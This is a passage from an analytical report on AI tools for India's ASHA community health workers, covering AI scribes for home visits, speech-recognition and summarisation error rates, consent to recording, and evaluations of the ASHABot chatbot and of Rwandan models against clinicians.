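The pilot's good user ratings are little evidence of whether ASHAs would keep using the app. Swaasa scored 84 out of 100 for ease of use at one health centre and 93 at the other. But the 32 people who answered were ANMs and other clinic staff, not ASHAs, and all 20 at the second centre gave the highest possible mark for usefulness on every question, which seems to reflect politeness more than their actual views. Panthula Uha, who leads a team of ASHAs in the area, recalls connection problems in the early days and says that some of her colleagues could find the app difficult. *Frontline Health Workers' Perspectives* (Quilter, Nyangacha and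 colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 health workers in Kenya about an app that identifies skin diseases from photographs. Connections were also a problem there, and a few of the workers admitted deferring to the app's answer.

Many such tools never get past the pilot stage. Andhra Pradesh chose Swaasa and 17 other start-ups from 297 proposals in a state competition, but Salcit had still not won a statewide contract anywhere when its chief executive spoke to CNA. He said the company had talked to every state government and did not know what more it would take. Those governments have a fair reason to hesitate, because they can learn little about how the app would do without the company's own staff from a pilot that had them at the door. A state could learn more by testing a random sample of the people the app clears, and by giving some villages the same number of TB tests based on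 symptoms alone.

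## Recording the visit and writing summaries

After an ASHA weighs and examines a baby, she has to write up the visit, often in several places and sometimes late at night. An ambient scribe, which is software that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note, could do much of this for her. Indian hospitals and clinics already use such scribes. For *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at four organisations that build or deploy them. One organisation reported about 2,500 deployments and another about 1,100. A village home would be a harder place to record than most clinics, because a baby may be crying, a ceiling fan may be running and a grandmother may answer for the mother.

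### From the mother's words to the reader's decision

Suppose the mother of the two-kilo baby says in Hindi, "His breathing has been slow since last night, and he has hardly fed." A speech recogniser transcribes this into Hindi text, and some systems then translate it into English. A language model picks out facts to fill in a form and writes a short summary. Finally, an ANM or doctor reads the summary and decides whether the baby needs to go to hospital. Each of these steps can introduce an error.

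| Step | What can go missing | What can creep in or change |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Words under the noise of a fan, and anything the mother shows without saying | A neighbour's remark or the television |
| Transcript | Quiet or half-finished phrases | A similar-sounding word, or the right words under the wrong speaker |
| Translation | Local terms for an illness | A different relative, medicine or time |
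| Form fields | Anything the form has no box for | "No" where nobody asked |
| Summary | A detail that looked minor | A plausible symptom nobody mentioned, or a lost "not" |
| Reader | A warning halfway down a long note | A guess about what the note leaves out |

*Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, points out that audio can't capture body language or visible distress. A limp, sleepy newborn makes no sound, so the ASHA would have to say aloud what she sees for it to be recorded.

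The transcript also has to show who is speaking. Relatives often speak for the patient in Indian consultations, and Jaiswal and colleagues warn that a scribe can attribute a patient's complaint to the clinician, which turns it into a clinical finding. If the mother says the baby is breathing normally and the scribe attributes her statement to the ASHA, the reader will think a health worker checked.

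Translating notes into English can help a model, but it can also introduce errors. *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* compared a model's output from Korean interview notes with its output from English translations of them. The notes did not support 30.2 per cent of the clues the model drew from the Korean, compared with 13.4 per cent of those it drew from the English. But one translation changed "mother" to "grandmother", and the mistake appeared in the final output.

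A person or AI filling in a form or writing a summary has to choose what to include. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, notes that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, while a record requires judging what can safely be left out.

### Slow breathing and a slow mother-in-law

The team behind ASHABot, the chatbot for ASHAs, documented several such errors in 2024. ASHAs sent about 27 per cent of their messages as voice recordings. In one recording, an ASHA asked about a newborn with slow breathing, and the software transcribed *saans* (breath) as *saas* (mother-in-law). During the earlier pilot it often transcribed Antara, an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna", and it translated the job title ASHA as "hope", the meaning of the Hindi word. Ramjee and colleagues report that the chatbot answered "I don't know" to 75 of the pilot's 374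 questions, mainly because of transcription and translation errors.

One of the team's four fixes was to send the ANM the original audio along with the transcript when the chatbot could not answer a spoken question. An earlier chatbot built on the same software had sent its experts only text, and some had misunderstood the questions. Sending the audio is the most reliable fix because every later version of the question comes from it, but the audio isn't always available. Some ASHAs probably dictated through the phone's keyboard, which sends only text, and many regularly deleted their chats because their phones were full.

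The chatbot also began giving GPT-4, the model that wrote its answers, each question in both Hindi and English. This repairs mistranslations such as "hope" for ASHA, because the Hindi still contains the original word. In a pilot comparison, 35 questions went unanswered with English alone and 32 with Hindi alone, and adding English to the Hindi left the count at 32. Using both languages also can't restore a word that the transcript already has wrong. In the mother-in-law case, the chatbot's reply suggested a translation error and then addressed slow breathing. Ramjee and colleagues credit the two versions of the question, but the Hindi text already had the wrong word, *saas*, and the oddness of a newborn with a slow mother-in-law probably helped more. An error that changed 15 hours without feeding to 5 would not look odd.

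Another fix was a list, initially of four pairs, that matched wrong words with their corrections for names such as Antara. Such a list takes little effort to make and works well for known errors. But it needs a new entry for each new medicine or scheme, and a careless entry, such as one that replaces "Anna" with "Antara", could change the name of a patient called Anna.

When the chatbot replied "I don't know", it showed the ASHA its transcript of her question so that she could see what had gone wrong and ask again. If it transcribed her question wrongly but still answered, she did not see the transcript. This would be a bigger problem with a scribe, which can nearly always produce a note from a bad transcript. A scribe for home visits would need to show the worker the main facts every time.

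### Speech recognition in Indian languages

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words people actually said. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to test eight models on 162 real interviews at a psychiatric teaching hospital. Staff had recorded the interviews on Android phones in ordinary wards and consulting rooms, which is close to what an ASHA could manage. These are the error rates for four of the models.

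| Model | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| Google speech-to-text | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Even the best model got about one word in five wrong in Hindi and one in three in Kannada. Most of Google's errors in Kannada were missing words, so it left out most of the conversation. Newer models may well do better, and psychiatric interviews are hard to transcribe because illness can change how people speak. But each recording had only two speakers, fewer than many home visits would have.

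Error rates also varied by speaker. With the Sarvam model, the median error rate was 56.8 per cent for patients and 50.5 per cent for doctors, and recordings of patients without a degree had more errors than those of graduates (43.2 against 37.6 per cent). These figures don't match the model's overall scores, so the gaps between groups are more informative than the rates themselves. Kumar and colleagues suggest that patients speak in shorter, more broken phrases and use more local words. Many of the mothers whom ASHAs visit probably speak this way too, so a scribe may record the health worker's advice better than the symptoms that prompted it.

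Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Losing either "not" or "um" from a ten-word sentence adds 10 per cent. One organisation that Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed therefore counts errors in important medical terms, while another mainly tracks cost and time. A third found that its automatic evaluator missed doses, drug names and spoken numbers. Each organisation uses its own recordings and measures, so a state health department cannot compare their products. A shared set of real home-visit recordings would help, but Jaiswal and colleagues found no large public set of real Indian consultations, and the recordings that Kumar and colleagues used are not public.

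These rates may not hold for Kinyarwanda, Swahili or Hausa. In a Rwandan study of more than 5,000 questions from community health workers, AI answers were slightly worse in the local language, according to CHW Central (2026). The study did not test records of whole conversations between a worker and a family.

### Four steps at 95 per cent

Even small error rates add up over several steps. If transcription, translation, form filling and summarising each leave 95 per cent of records intact, and their errors are independent, the share that comes through all four is

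0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

About 185 out of 1,000 visit records would have at least one error. For 95 per cent of records to have no errors, each step would have to be right about 98.7 per cent of the time.

Real errors are not independent. A noisy room can spoil the transcript and the steps that follow, so the same records may fail more than once. If all the errors fell on the same 50 records, 95 per cent would still be intact, compared with 80 per cent if no record had more than one error. Assuming independence therefore gives a result close to the worst case. A later step can also correct an earlier error, as GPT-4 did with the mother-in-law.

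Adding a step meant to improve accuracy can make notes less accurate. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. Across 25 notes, this produced 25 serious fabrications and 47 serious omissions, compared with 4 and 24 when the model wrote the note directly, following well-structured instructions. A similar problem could arise if software fills in a form first and then writes the summary from the form alone.

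### What AI notes leave out, invent and change

An omission leaves out something that mattered, and an invention adds something that nobody said. A changed meaning misstates something that was said, for example by adding or dropping a "not" or attributing one person's illness to another. Many studies count changed meanings as inventions, or "hallucinations".

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from English transcripts of mock doctor's appointments, using 18 different sets of instructions and workflows. Fifty doctors helped check the notes, with two reviewing each one. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) had no support in the transcript. Of these, 84 were major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes also omitted relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45 per cent), and 286 of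 these omissions were major.

The average note had 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major inventions, so a patient was over three times as likely to be affected by a major omission. Asgari and colleagues stress that each invention was more likely to be major (44 per cent, against 17 per cent of omissions), but there were far more omissions. More than half of the 191 "hallucinations" changed the meaning of what was said rather than inventing something: 56 contradicted the conversation, 33 got the context wrong and 20 got a cause wrong.

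These rates cover only the summarising step, since GPT-4 started from finished English transcripts. Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of the model. Their best instructions did much better than the average, with two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes, but that result may overstate how well the method works because the team picked the best of many attempts on the same small set of consultations. The team also had a commercial interest, as they worked at Tortus AI, a London company whose product supplied the starting instructions. An earlier study that they cite found an average of one error and four omissions in each note written by a person, and an ASHA filling in forms at midnight may well do worse.

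Results from real clinics are similar. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 doctors in California who used a commercial scribe in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of its notes. They found that 18 per cent of the notes left out information, 11.5 per cent contained invented information, and 9.3 per cent misattributed or wrongly included real remarks. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. About 5 per cent of the notes had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as leaving out a report of weight loss and fatigue.

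The 11.5 per cent can't be compared directly with Asgari and colleagues' 1.47 per cent, because the first is a share of notes and the second a share of sentences. GPT-4's notes averaged 29 sentences, so its rate was about 42 inventions per 100 notes. The Californian doctors may have had a better scribe. They may also have missed errors, because they checked the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, rather than against a transcript.

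Background talk also causes errors. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports critical inaccuracies in 6 of 68 AI notes from an orthopaedic office. In five of the six, the software had put unrelated background words or fragments of conversation into important parts of the note. This could happen more often in a one-room house with visitors.

No single error rate applies to all medical summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of these summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which rates of invented information ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Of those studies, 87 per cent used only English text, and just one analysed the risk to patients.

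### The reader who was not there

An ASHA who reads a draft at the end of a visit can check it against her memory, but the ANM who reads it the next day can't. If the note wrongly records a fever, the ANM can at least question it, and it may conflict with the temperature in the next field. But if the note omits the baby's poor feeding, it still reads like a complete account of a healthy baby, and the ANM can't tell whether the baby fed well, the ASHA forgot to ask, or the software dropped the answer.

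At the rates from Asgari and colleagues, 100 notes would contain 19 major inventions and 64 major omissions. If a reader who was absent from the visit caught half of the inventions but only one in 20 of the omissions (both hypothetical catch rates), she would miss about 9 inventions and 60 omissions.

Emergency departments have a similar problem when one team hands patients over to another. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared handover notes written by AI with those written by doctors. Reviewers rated the AI notes 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.16 for the doctors' notes, and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.50.

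Automatic checks can miss the same errors as the ANM. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes a check that splits a draft into separate claims and uses GPT-4o to test whether the transcript supports each one. This can catch invented facts but not omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to test. In daily use the only transcript would usually be the software's own, so the check would also accept a mother-in-law who appeared there by mistake.

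A better form can make some omissions visible. For each danger sign in a newborn, it could offer "yes", "no" and "not established", with no default. An ANM who sees "feeding: not established" knows to phone. Asgari and colleagues similarly revised their instructions to GPT-4 so that it would write "unknown" where information was missing and include important negative findings. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10.

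Longer notes are a less attractive remedy for omissions. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, they tended to have fewer omissions but more invented details, and they would take longer to review. A camera can pick up things that audio misses, such as the label on a medicine box. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories and found errors in 46 of 2,160 data points. Only 10 of these were omissions, and the other 36 were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy, which would reassure a reader more than a blank would.

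### Time saved and time spent checking

A scribe saves time only if checking a draft is quicker than writing the record. The ASHAs in the ASHABot study usually visited about ten households in a six-hour day. In an invented example where writing up a visit takes 8 minutes and checking a draft takes 3, a scribe saves an ASHA 50 minutes a day. If she has to replay each 15-minute conversation to find out what is missing, she loses 70 minutes. She therefore has to check drafts from memory, and she will remember most before she leaves the house. If she checks all ten drafts at the end of the day, she may approve them without reading them to save time.

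The health worker may also need to hear the summary to check it, since some ASHAs in the ASHABot study had trouble reading or typing Hindi. Playing the main points back to the mother would be better still, because she knows what she said and can notice what is missing, but some of what she says is too private to play in front of her family.

Experience with doctors suggests that some people will check drafts far more carefully than others. In the Californian pilot, the average share of a draft's words that each doctor changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Doctors left 14.9 per cent of 960 notes unedited, but they may still have read them, since they reported no errors in 68 per cent of the notes they rated. Staff in another study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, considered their scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submitting it.

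For an ASHA, the time saved also depends on whether the draft fills in her existing forms or becomes one more document to copy from. Filling in all the forms at once would save the most time, but it would also copy any error into all of them.

### Recording home visits in Rwanda

A study in Rwanda has tried recording community health workers' visits on a large scale. Its protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), calls for 800 recorded consultations in two north-western districts, Nyabihu and Musanze. Fifty workers in each district use their phones to record visits about new health complaints. The team transcribes the recordings, uses software to translate them from Kinyarwanda into English, removes identifying details and gives the text to GPT-4. The model then produces a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a proposed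 plan.

PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) describes the trial as "silent", meaning the health workers never see GPT-4's output, so it can't affect anyone's care. Panels of three Rwandan doctors read each transcript and agree on whether the patient needed a referral. The main result will be how often the worker and GPT-4 each made the decision the panel considers right.

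This design tests GPT-4 on real conversations at little risk to patients, but it may judge the health workers unfairly. A worker decides with the child in front of her, while the panel judges her decision from the transcript alone. If she refers a child because he looks limp, and nobody says so aloud, the panel may count her referral as a mistake. GPT-4 also has only the transcript, so it is likely to agree with the panel more often than it should. Relying on the transcript also hides transcription errors, because neither GPT-4 nor the doctors on the panel can see a symptom that is missing from the text. A second analysis should correct part of the problem by adding what happened to the patient after 5 or 14 days and any report from the health centre.

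The team planned to use the first 10 to 20 transcripts to check recording quality and transcription accuracy. Publishing those checks would be useful in itself, because they would show how well recording and transcription work in Kinyarwanda. PATH, the non-profit that leads the trial, promised results in September 2025, and the protocol expected them in late 2025. The team does not appear to have published any results by early October 2026.

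### Consent to recording in the home

In the Rwandan study, the health worker explains the recording before each consultation and asks for written consent on a form in Kinyarwanda. For patients aged 12 to 18, both the patient and their guardian must agree. Anyone can refuse and still get the usual care. The study excludes emergencies, which would leave little time for a proper explanation.

The protocol also measures how patients felt about the recording, but the same health worker asks them straight after the visit. Many would find it awkward to tell a neighbour who has just treated their child that she made them uncomfortable. The separate questionnaire and discussion groups for workers may produce franker answers about the workers' own experience, but not about their patients'.

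An ASHA's request for consent would put similar pressure on families. A mother who depends on her for vaccines and a lift to hospital may agree without feeling free to refuse. The pressure could grow if the ASHA's pay came to depend on recording visits, as it already depends on other data entry, because a family's refusal would then cost her money. To get real consent, a programme would have to pay her the same whether or not a visit is recorded.

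The mother's signature also doesn't cover everyone else in the house. The microphone picks up her husband, the grandmother and any neighbour who drops in. The mother also agrees to the recording before she knows what she will want to say. She might mention a contraceptive that her husband doesn't know about, or violence at home, and then need the ASHA to stop the recording and delete that part. Or she might not mention it at all because she is being recorded.

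Keeping the audio is the best way to correct a bad transcript, but deleting it is safest for the family, especially if it is on the ASHA's own phone. A reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the audio and delete it once the ASHA has checked the record and the ANM has had a few days to query it. The family should be asked separately whether the recording can be used to improve the software. One of the companies that Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed keeps both its drafts and the clinicians' corrections to improve its software, subject to customer agreements, but in a clinic the customer is the health provider, not the patient. Removing names from recordings also takes work. For Kumar and colleagues' study, two psychiatrists listened to all 162 recordings to check that they were intelligible and contained no patients' names or phone numbers, which would be impossible for recordings from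 a million ASHAs.

An ASHA could avoid much of this by dictating a one-minute account after she leaves the house. The software would have one familiar voice to transcribe, and no one in the family would be recorded. Her account would leave out anything she forgot or didn't notice, as her handwritten notes do now. But she could describe the limp baby, whose condition a recording of the visit might not have captured.

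## Answering health workers' questions

ASHAs need answers during visits as much as they need records afterward. In mid-2024, an ASHA in Rajasthan asked ASHABot, "If a child weighs two kilos, how should he be cared for? At home?" Without the chatbot, she could have phoned her ANM, saved the question for a meeting or asked other ASHAs. But other ASHAs may give conflicting answers. The George Institute's *Building AI Solutions Based on Essential Needs, Not Just Hype (Part 2)* describes an ASHA who asks her WhatsApp group whether a pregnant woman's nausea is normal and gets a different answer from everyone.

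### How ASHABot finds an answer

The Indian non-profit Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built ASHABot on WhatsApp using GPT-4. A language model on its own answers from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date or reflect another country's guidelines, and it sometimes makes things up. ASHABot therefore uses retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in approved documents and the model answers from them.

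The team began with the government's seven-part ASHA training module and tested the chatbot on 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. The chatbot could not answer 76, mostly because the module did not cover the topic, so the team added documents and repeated the exercise twice. The chatbot's collection has about 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*.

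Retrieval software usually cuts documents into short passages and turns each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then looks for the passages with the most similar numbers. A common measure is

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is close to 1 if the question and the passage are about the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. GPT-4 then receives the question with the best-matching passages and writes the reply.

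A passage with a high similarity is on the right subject but may still be wrong for the patient. The question about a two-kilo child would probably match a passage on caring for small babies at home, even if the child was cold and refusing to feed.

If the passages contain no answer, ASHABot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several ANMs. Ramjee and colleagues adapted the system from a chatbot for cataract patients that sent every answer to an expert for checking. ANMs are too busy to check every answer, so when ASHABot finds one in the passages, it reaches the ASHA unchecked. She still decides what to do with it, so this is assistance rather than automation. But she asked because she did not know the answer, which makes it hard for her to notice a mistake.

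### The pilot

Between March and May 2024, field workers from Khushi Baby put 374 questions to the chatbot and judged its replies.

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 273 | 73.0% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 | 4.5% |
| Inaccurate | 9 | 2.4% |
| "I don't know" | 75 | 20.1% |

Of the 299 questions the chatbot did answer, it got 9 (3 per cent) wrong. This is a good result for a 2024 model. But field workers judged the answers, and they would have marked a wrong answer as accurate if they believed it themselves. Most of the "I don't know" replies came from the transcription and translation errors described earlier.

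Three of the nine inaccurate answers came from conflicts in the official documents, such as inconsistent doses. A better model would not fix these. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates, which works if the newest document is also the right one. The Assam leaflet and the national job aid for low-weight babies also disagree about when an ASHA should refer a baby who is not gaining weight. A health department has to settle such a conflict, and should do so before a chatbot gives thousands of ASHAs one of the two rules.

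Two doctors on the team also scored samples of the answers for accuracy. One gave 63 answers an average score of 93.7 per cent, and the other gave 100 answers an average of 85 per cent. The second doctor presumably gave some answers partial credit, because the scores varied much less than they would have if each answer had been marked simply right or wrong. The 85 per cent average therefore does not mean that 15 answers were wrong. It is unclear how many answers could have harmed a patient.

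Before the two doctors did their scoring, the team used a language model to compare ASHABot's answers to 50 questions with answers that doctors and ANMs had written independently. ASHABot scored 87.9 per cent for accuracy against the doctors' answers and 96.1 per cent against the ANMs'. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance, but it could also be because doctors know enough to expose some errors that ANMs would miss.

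### When the chatbot had no answer

Twenty ASHAs and 15 ANMs in Salumbar district then used ASHABot for 107 days, from May to August 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, including 555 from one woman. The system classified 1,612 of the messages as clinical questions and answered 1,348 of them (83.6 per cent) without human help. This share may overstate how well the system performs, because 59 per cent of all messages were follow-up questions suggested by the chatbot, which the ASHA only had to tap.

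If the pilot's 3 per cent error rate held in the field, about 40 of the 1,348 answers were wrong. Ramjee and colleagues monitored the conversations but did not report an accuracy rate. After a fifth of its answers, the chatbot asked whether they had helped, and 95.7 per cent of the ASHAs' responses were "yes". But an ASHA who doesn't know the right answer can find a wrong one helpful.

The other 264 questions went to the ANMs. Because ANMs have limited training themselves, the system required at least three to agree before it sent an answer. GPT-4 compared their replies and took the majority view. If there were too few replies or a tie, the system asked more ANMs.

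It sent them 6,915 requests in all, or about 26 for each question. ANMs agreed to look at a question 1,491 times and sent 788 messages. On average, each question got 2.28 answers, fewer than the three it needed, and only 19 questions reached a consensus. An ANM took about 31 hours on average to reply, and a consensus answer took about 59 hours to reach the ASHA, who had typically found an answer elsewhere by then.

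The remaining 245 questions, or 93 per cent, got no consensus answer. For urgent ones, ASHAs turned to their handbooks, the internet, ANMs or doctors. One ASHA had asked what to do after giving infants too much iron syrup, and a health officer reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked three times for a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two she already knew.

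The ANMs had good reasons not to reply. They got no pay or other reward for replying, and most saw it as just one more online task. Some thought the questions too basic, and some feared blame for a wrong answer. The questions were also hard to answer as sent. One ASHA asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave the ANM no way to ask her which. An ASHA who asked something in the evening had to wait at least until the next day, because no ANM replied after 5 pm.

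The need for three matching answers lengthened the delay and may not have made the answers much safer, since ANMs can share a mistaken belief. One ASHA thought women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her ANM, who agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues consider the chatbot's answer correct, but three ANMs who shared the ASHA's belief could have outvoted it.

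By the time of Microsoft's article, 869 ASHAs had joined and sent more than 24,000 messages. According to the article, the nurses' answers come back "within hours", but it gives no new measurements, so it is unclear whether the answers now come faster.

### Paid time and a deadline

Paying someone to answer these questions would cost less than the failure in Rajasthan might suggest. The 20 ASHAs produced about 2.5 unanswered questions a day. If each question took a nurse 10 minutes, the group would need 25 minutes of her time a day. A nurse who spent six hours a day answering questions could handle 36, enough for about 290 ASHAs. At the same rate, a million ASHAs would need about 3,400 nurses, not counting cover for weekends and leave. Letting ASHAs correct garbled questions before they go to a nurse, as Ramjee and colleagues recommend, would reduce the number of nurses needed.

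Answers also need a deadline. In *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, Kaur, Ray and colleagues report that when an ANM at a vaccination session is unsure about a child who has missed a dose, she phones the medical officer. If he is too busy to pick up, she has to let the child go, so an answer 59 hours later would be too late to help her.

A programme could give the nurse on duty 15 minutes to answer a question that mentions a danger sign, and until the evening for anything else. If she missed the deadline, the software would pass the question to a second person and notify the ASHA that nobody had answered yet. The ASHA could then stop waiting and, if she was worried, take the patient to a clinic. ASHAs using ASHABot got no such notice, and some asked the same question again later.

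### Five models and the Rwandan clinicians

Paying nurses to answer would make less sense if a model gave better answers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models did, using questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts. In a one-day workshop, the workers learned to describe a patient's symptoms and history, their own assessment, what they had done and what they wanted to know. They recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, and nurses rejected 1,534, leaving 5,609.

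Five models, six senior nurses and 14 general practitioners with two to five years of experience answered the questions. Six senior doctors then rated the answers to a random sample of 506 questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and fit with local conditions.

| Who answered | Average score in English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
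| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |
| General practitioners | about 3.7 |

All five models beat the general practitioners and nurses on every criterion. The doctors rated Kinyarwanda answers to 105 of the 506 questions. Meditron's output in Kinyarwanda was unusable. The other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still scored higher than the clinicians.

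The models were also far cheaper. An answer cost an average of $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, compared with $3.80 from a nurse and $5.43 from a general practitioner. Rutunda and colleagues say that the human fees were probably higher than normal. But even if a nurse's real cost were a tenth of the fee, a nurse's answer would still cost more than 80 times as much as a model's answer in Kinyarwanda.

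### What the ratings leave out

This is strong evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 could write better answers to well-described cases than busy clinicians could, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to patients.

The test questions were easier to answer than those ASHABot received. Nurses had removed questions that lacked the information needed for a sound answer, and linguists had corrected the transcripts by hand. The test would therefore exclude a question about a dose that didn't mention the patient's age, which a good clinician would ask for before answering. Each exchange was also limited to one question and one answer, so neither the models nor the clinicians could ask for more information.

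The raters also seem to have preferred long, well-organised answers. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including important information. They earned the same fee however much they wrote, so they had a reason to be brief. A worker standing beside a sick child may find "take her to the health centre now" more useful than five good paragraphs, but the raters would probably score it lower.

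An average can also hide rare dangerous answers. If 97 of 100 answers scored 4.67 and the other three scored 1, the average would still be 4.56, the same as Gemini's. Two of the criteria covered how severe and how likely harm would be, but a high average on these would not rule out a few answers that could kill someone. A health department needs to know how many answers fell below an acceptable level and which questions produced them.

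Even a perfect answer helps a patient only if the worker understands and believes it, the health centre has the medicine, and the family agrees to the treatment. Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not follow the advice, and call for field studies that measure patients' health.

### Who marks the answers

Checking every answer would cost far more than producing it. The senior doctors in Rwanda earned $9.17 for each assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that checking one answer per working day for each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price. Producing those answers would cost about $66,000, at $0.0044 each.

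Having another model mark the answers could save money. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a preprint that used questions from Rwandan community health workers, compared five models with six expert clinicians as markers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the experts on only four of the 11 criteria, and combining several models into a "jury" raised that to just five. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, and the models' marking was substantially worse in Kinyarwanda.

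The human experts were inconsistent too, so a model that disagreed with them was not always wrong. Newer models may also be better graders. But a health department that used a lenient model to approve another model's answers could see excellent scores while patients received bad advice.

Doctors can check a sample instead. Marking 1,000 randomly chosen answers a month at the full $9.17 each would cost about $110,000 a year. If 3 per cent of the answers were wrong, each month's sample would normally estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, which is precise enough to notice if an update to the model or the documents doubled it. Sampling would miss most individual errors, so a harsh automatic marker could also flag suspicious answers for a doctor to read first.

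### Three other Indian chatbots

India has several other chatbots for health workers, with less published evidence behind them than ASHABot has.

| Chatbot | Source of its answers | Reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASHABot | GPT-4 and about 40 official documents | 869 ASHAs in Udaipur, Rajasthan | Rated answers and a 107-day field study |
| SMARThealth GPT | GPT-4 and Indian guidelines | Prototype tested in Telangana and Haryana | Workshops and field tests of its design |
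| HealthVaani | AI assistant using government guidelines | 801 users in six states | Usage figures |
| Pneumococcal vaccine chatbot | Fixed answers matched to keywords | Selected districts | Interviews and ratings after a demonstration |

The SMARThealth GPT team, which built a chatbot for questions about pregnancy, did the most to find out what ASHAs ask. It first had a model generate likely questions from the guidelines, then held workshops where groups of ASHAs sorted 120 printed question cards into "often asked", "sometimes asked" and "never asked". The workshops produced nearly 200 real questions. A factsheet from The George Institute (2024) describes a plan to pair such questions with clinically validated answers. These pairs would make a good test set for any chatbot.

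The team had built a chatbot for typed questions, but in the first field test, one ASHA looked puzzled when asked to type, and another said she never typed anything on her phone. The team switched to spoken questions and added a feature that rephrases them. The institute's account includes no accuracy figures.

Wadhwani AI, the maker of the baby-weighing app Shishu Maapan, also makes HealthVaani. It developed HealthVaani with two government ministries, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting its expansion, according to AI Spectrum India. ASHAs can speak their questions and get answers in Hindi, English, Odia or a mixture of Hindi and English, Saxena reported from the summit in Delhi. Wadhwani AI counted 14,671 questions by January 2026, or about 18 per user. That indicates some demand, but a state government can't tell from it how many of the answers were right.

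The vaccine chatbot uses older technology. John Snow India, a health consultancy, developed it for the national launch of the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. An ANM types keywords, and the chatbot returns a fixed answer based on government-approved questions and answers. It can't give a made-up dose, but it also can't help someone who types the wrong keyword or has an unusual case.

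Kaur and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer, interviewed 74 ANMs in four states in September 2024. None had heard of the chatbot, largely because staff had changed posts since the launch. After a demonstration, 61 said they would rather try a chatbot before asking another person. This was a first impression, and many had received incomplete or inaccurate replies during the demonstration. For example, one ANM who asked what the vaccine cost was told only that it was expensive.

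Medical officers and ANMs said most questions from the field were about children who had missed doses, but the chatbot offered little help with these. ANMs in Arunachal Pradesh asked for a live chat with a person, "like customer service". A district officer wanted the chatbot never to reply "sorry". That would be a mistake if it meant guessing, because an ANM who is told "I don't know" at least knows to ask someone else.

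### Settled guidance, a patient's case and a family fight

Chatbots like these are best suited to questions with the same answer for everyone, such as when the second dose of a vaccine is due or whether the Antara contraceptive injection causes permanent infertility. ASHAs found ASHABot especially useful for numbers, such as the dosing schedule of the contraceptive tablet Centchroman, which changes from week to week. The main risks are old or conflicting documents, but one correction can fix an error for every ASHA. Official guidance can also be one-sided. Ramjee and colleagues warn that government documents may play down the side effects of contraceptives, in which case a chatbot that answers only from those documents would do the same.

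Questions about a missed dose also have settled answers, but the right one depends on the child's age and which doses the child has had. A short form that requires those facts and applies the official schedule would probably be safer than an open chat, because the ANM couldn't leave either one out.

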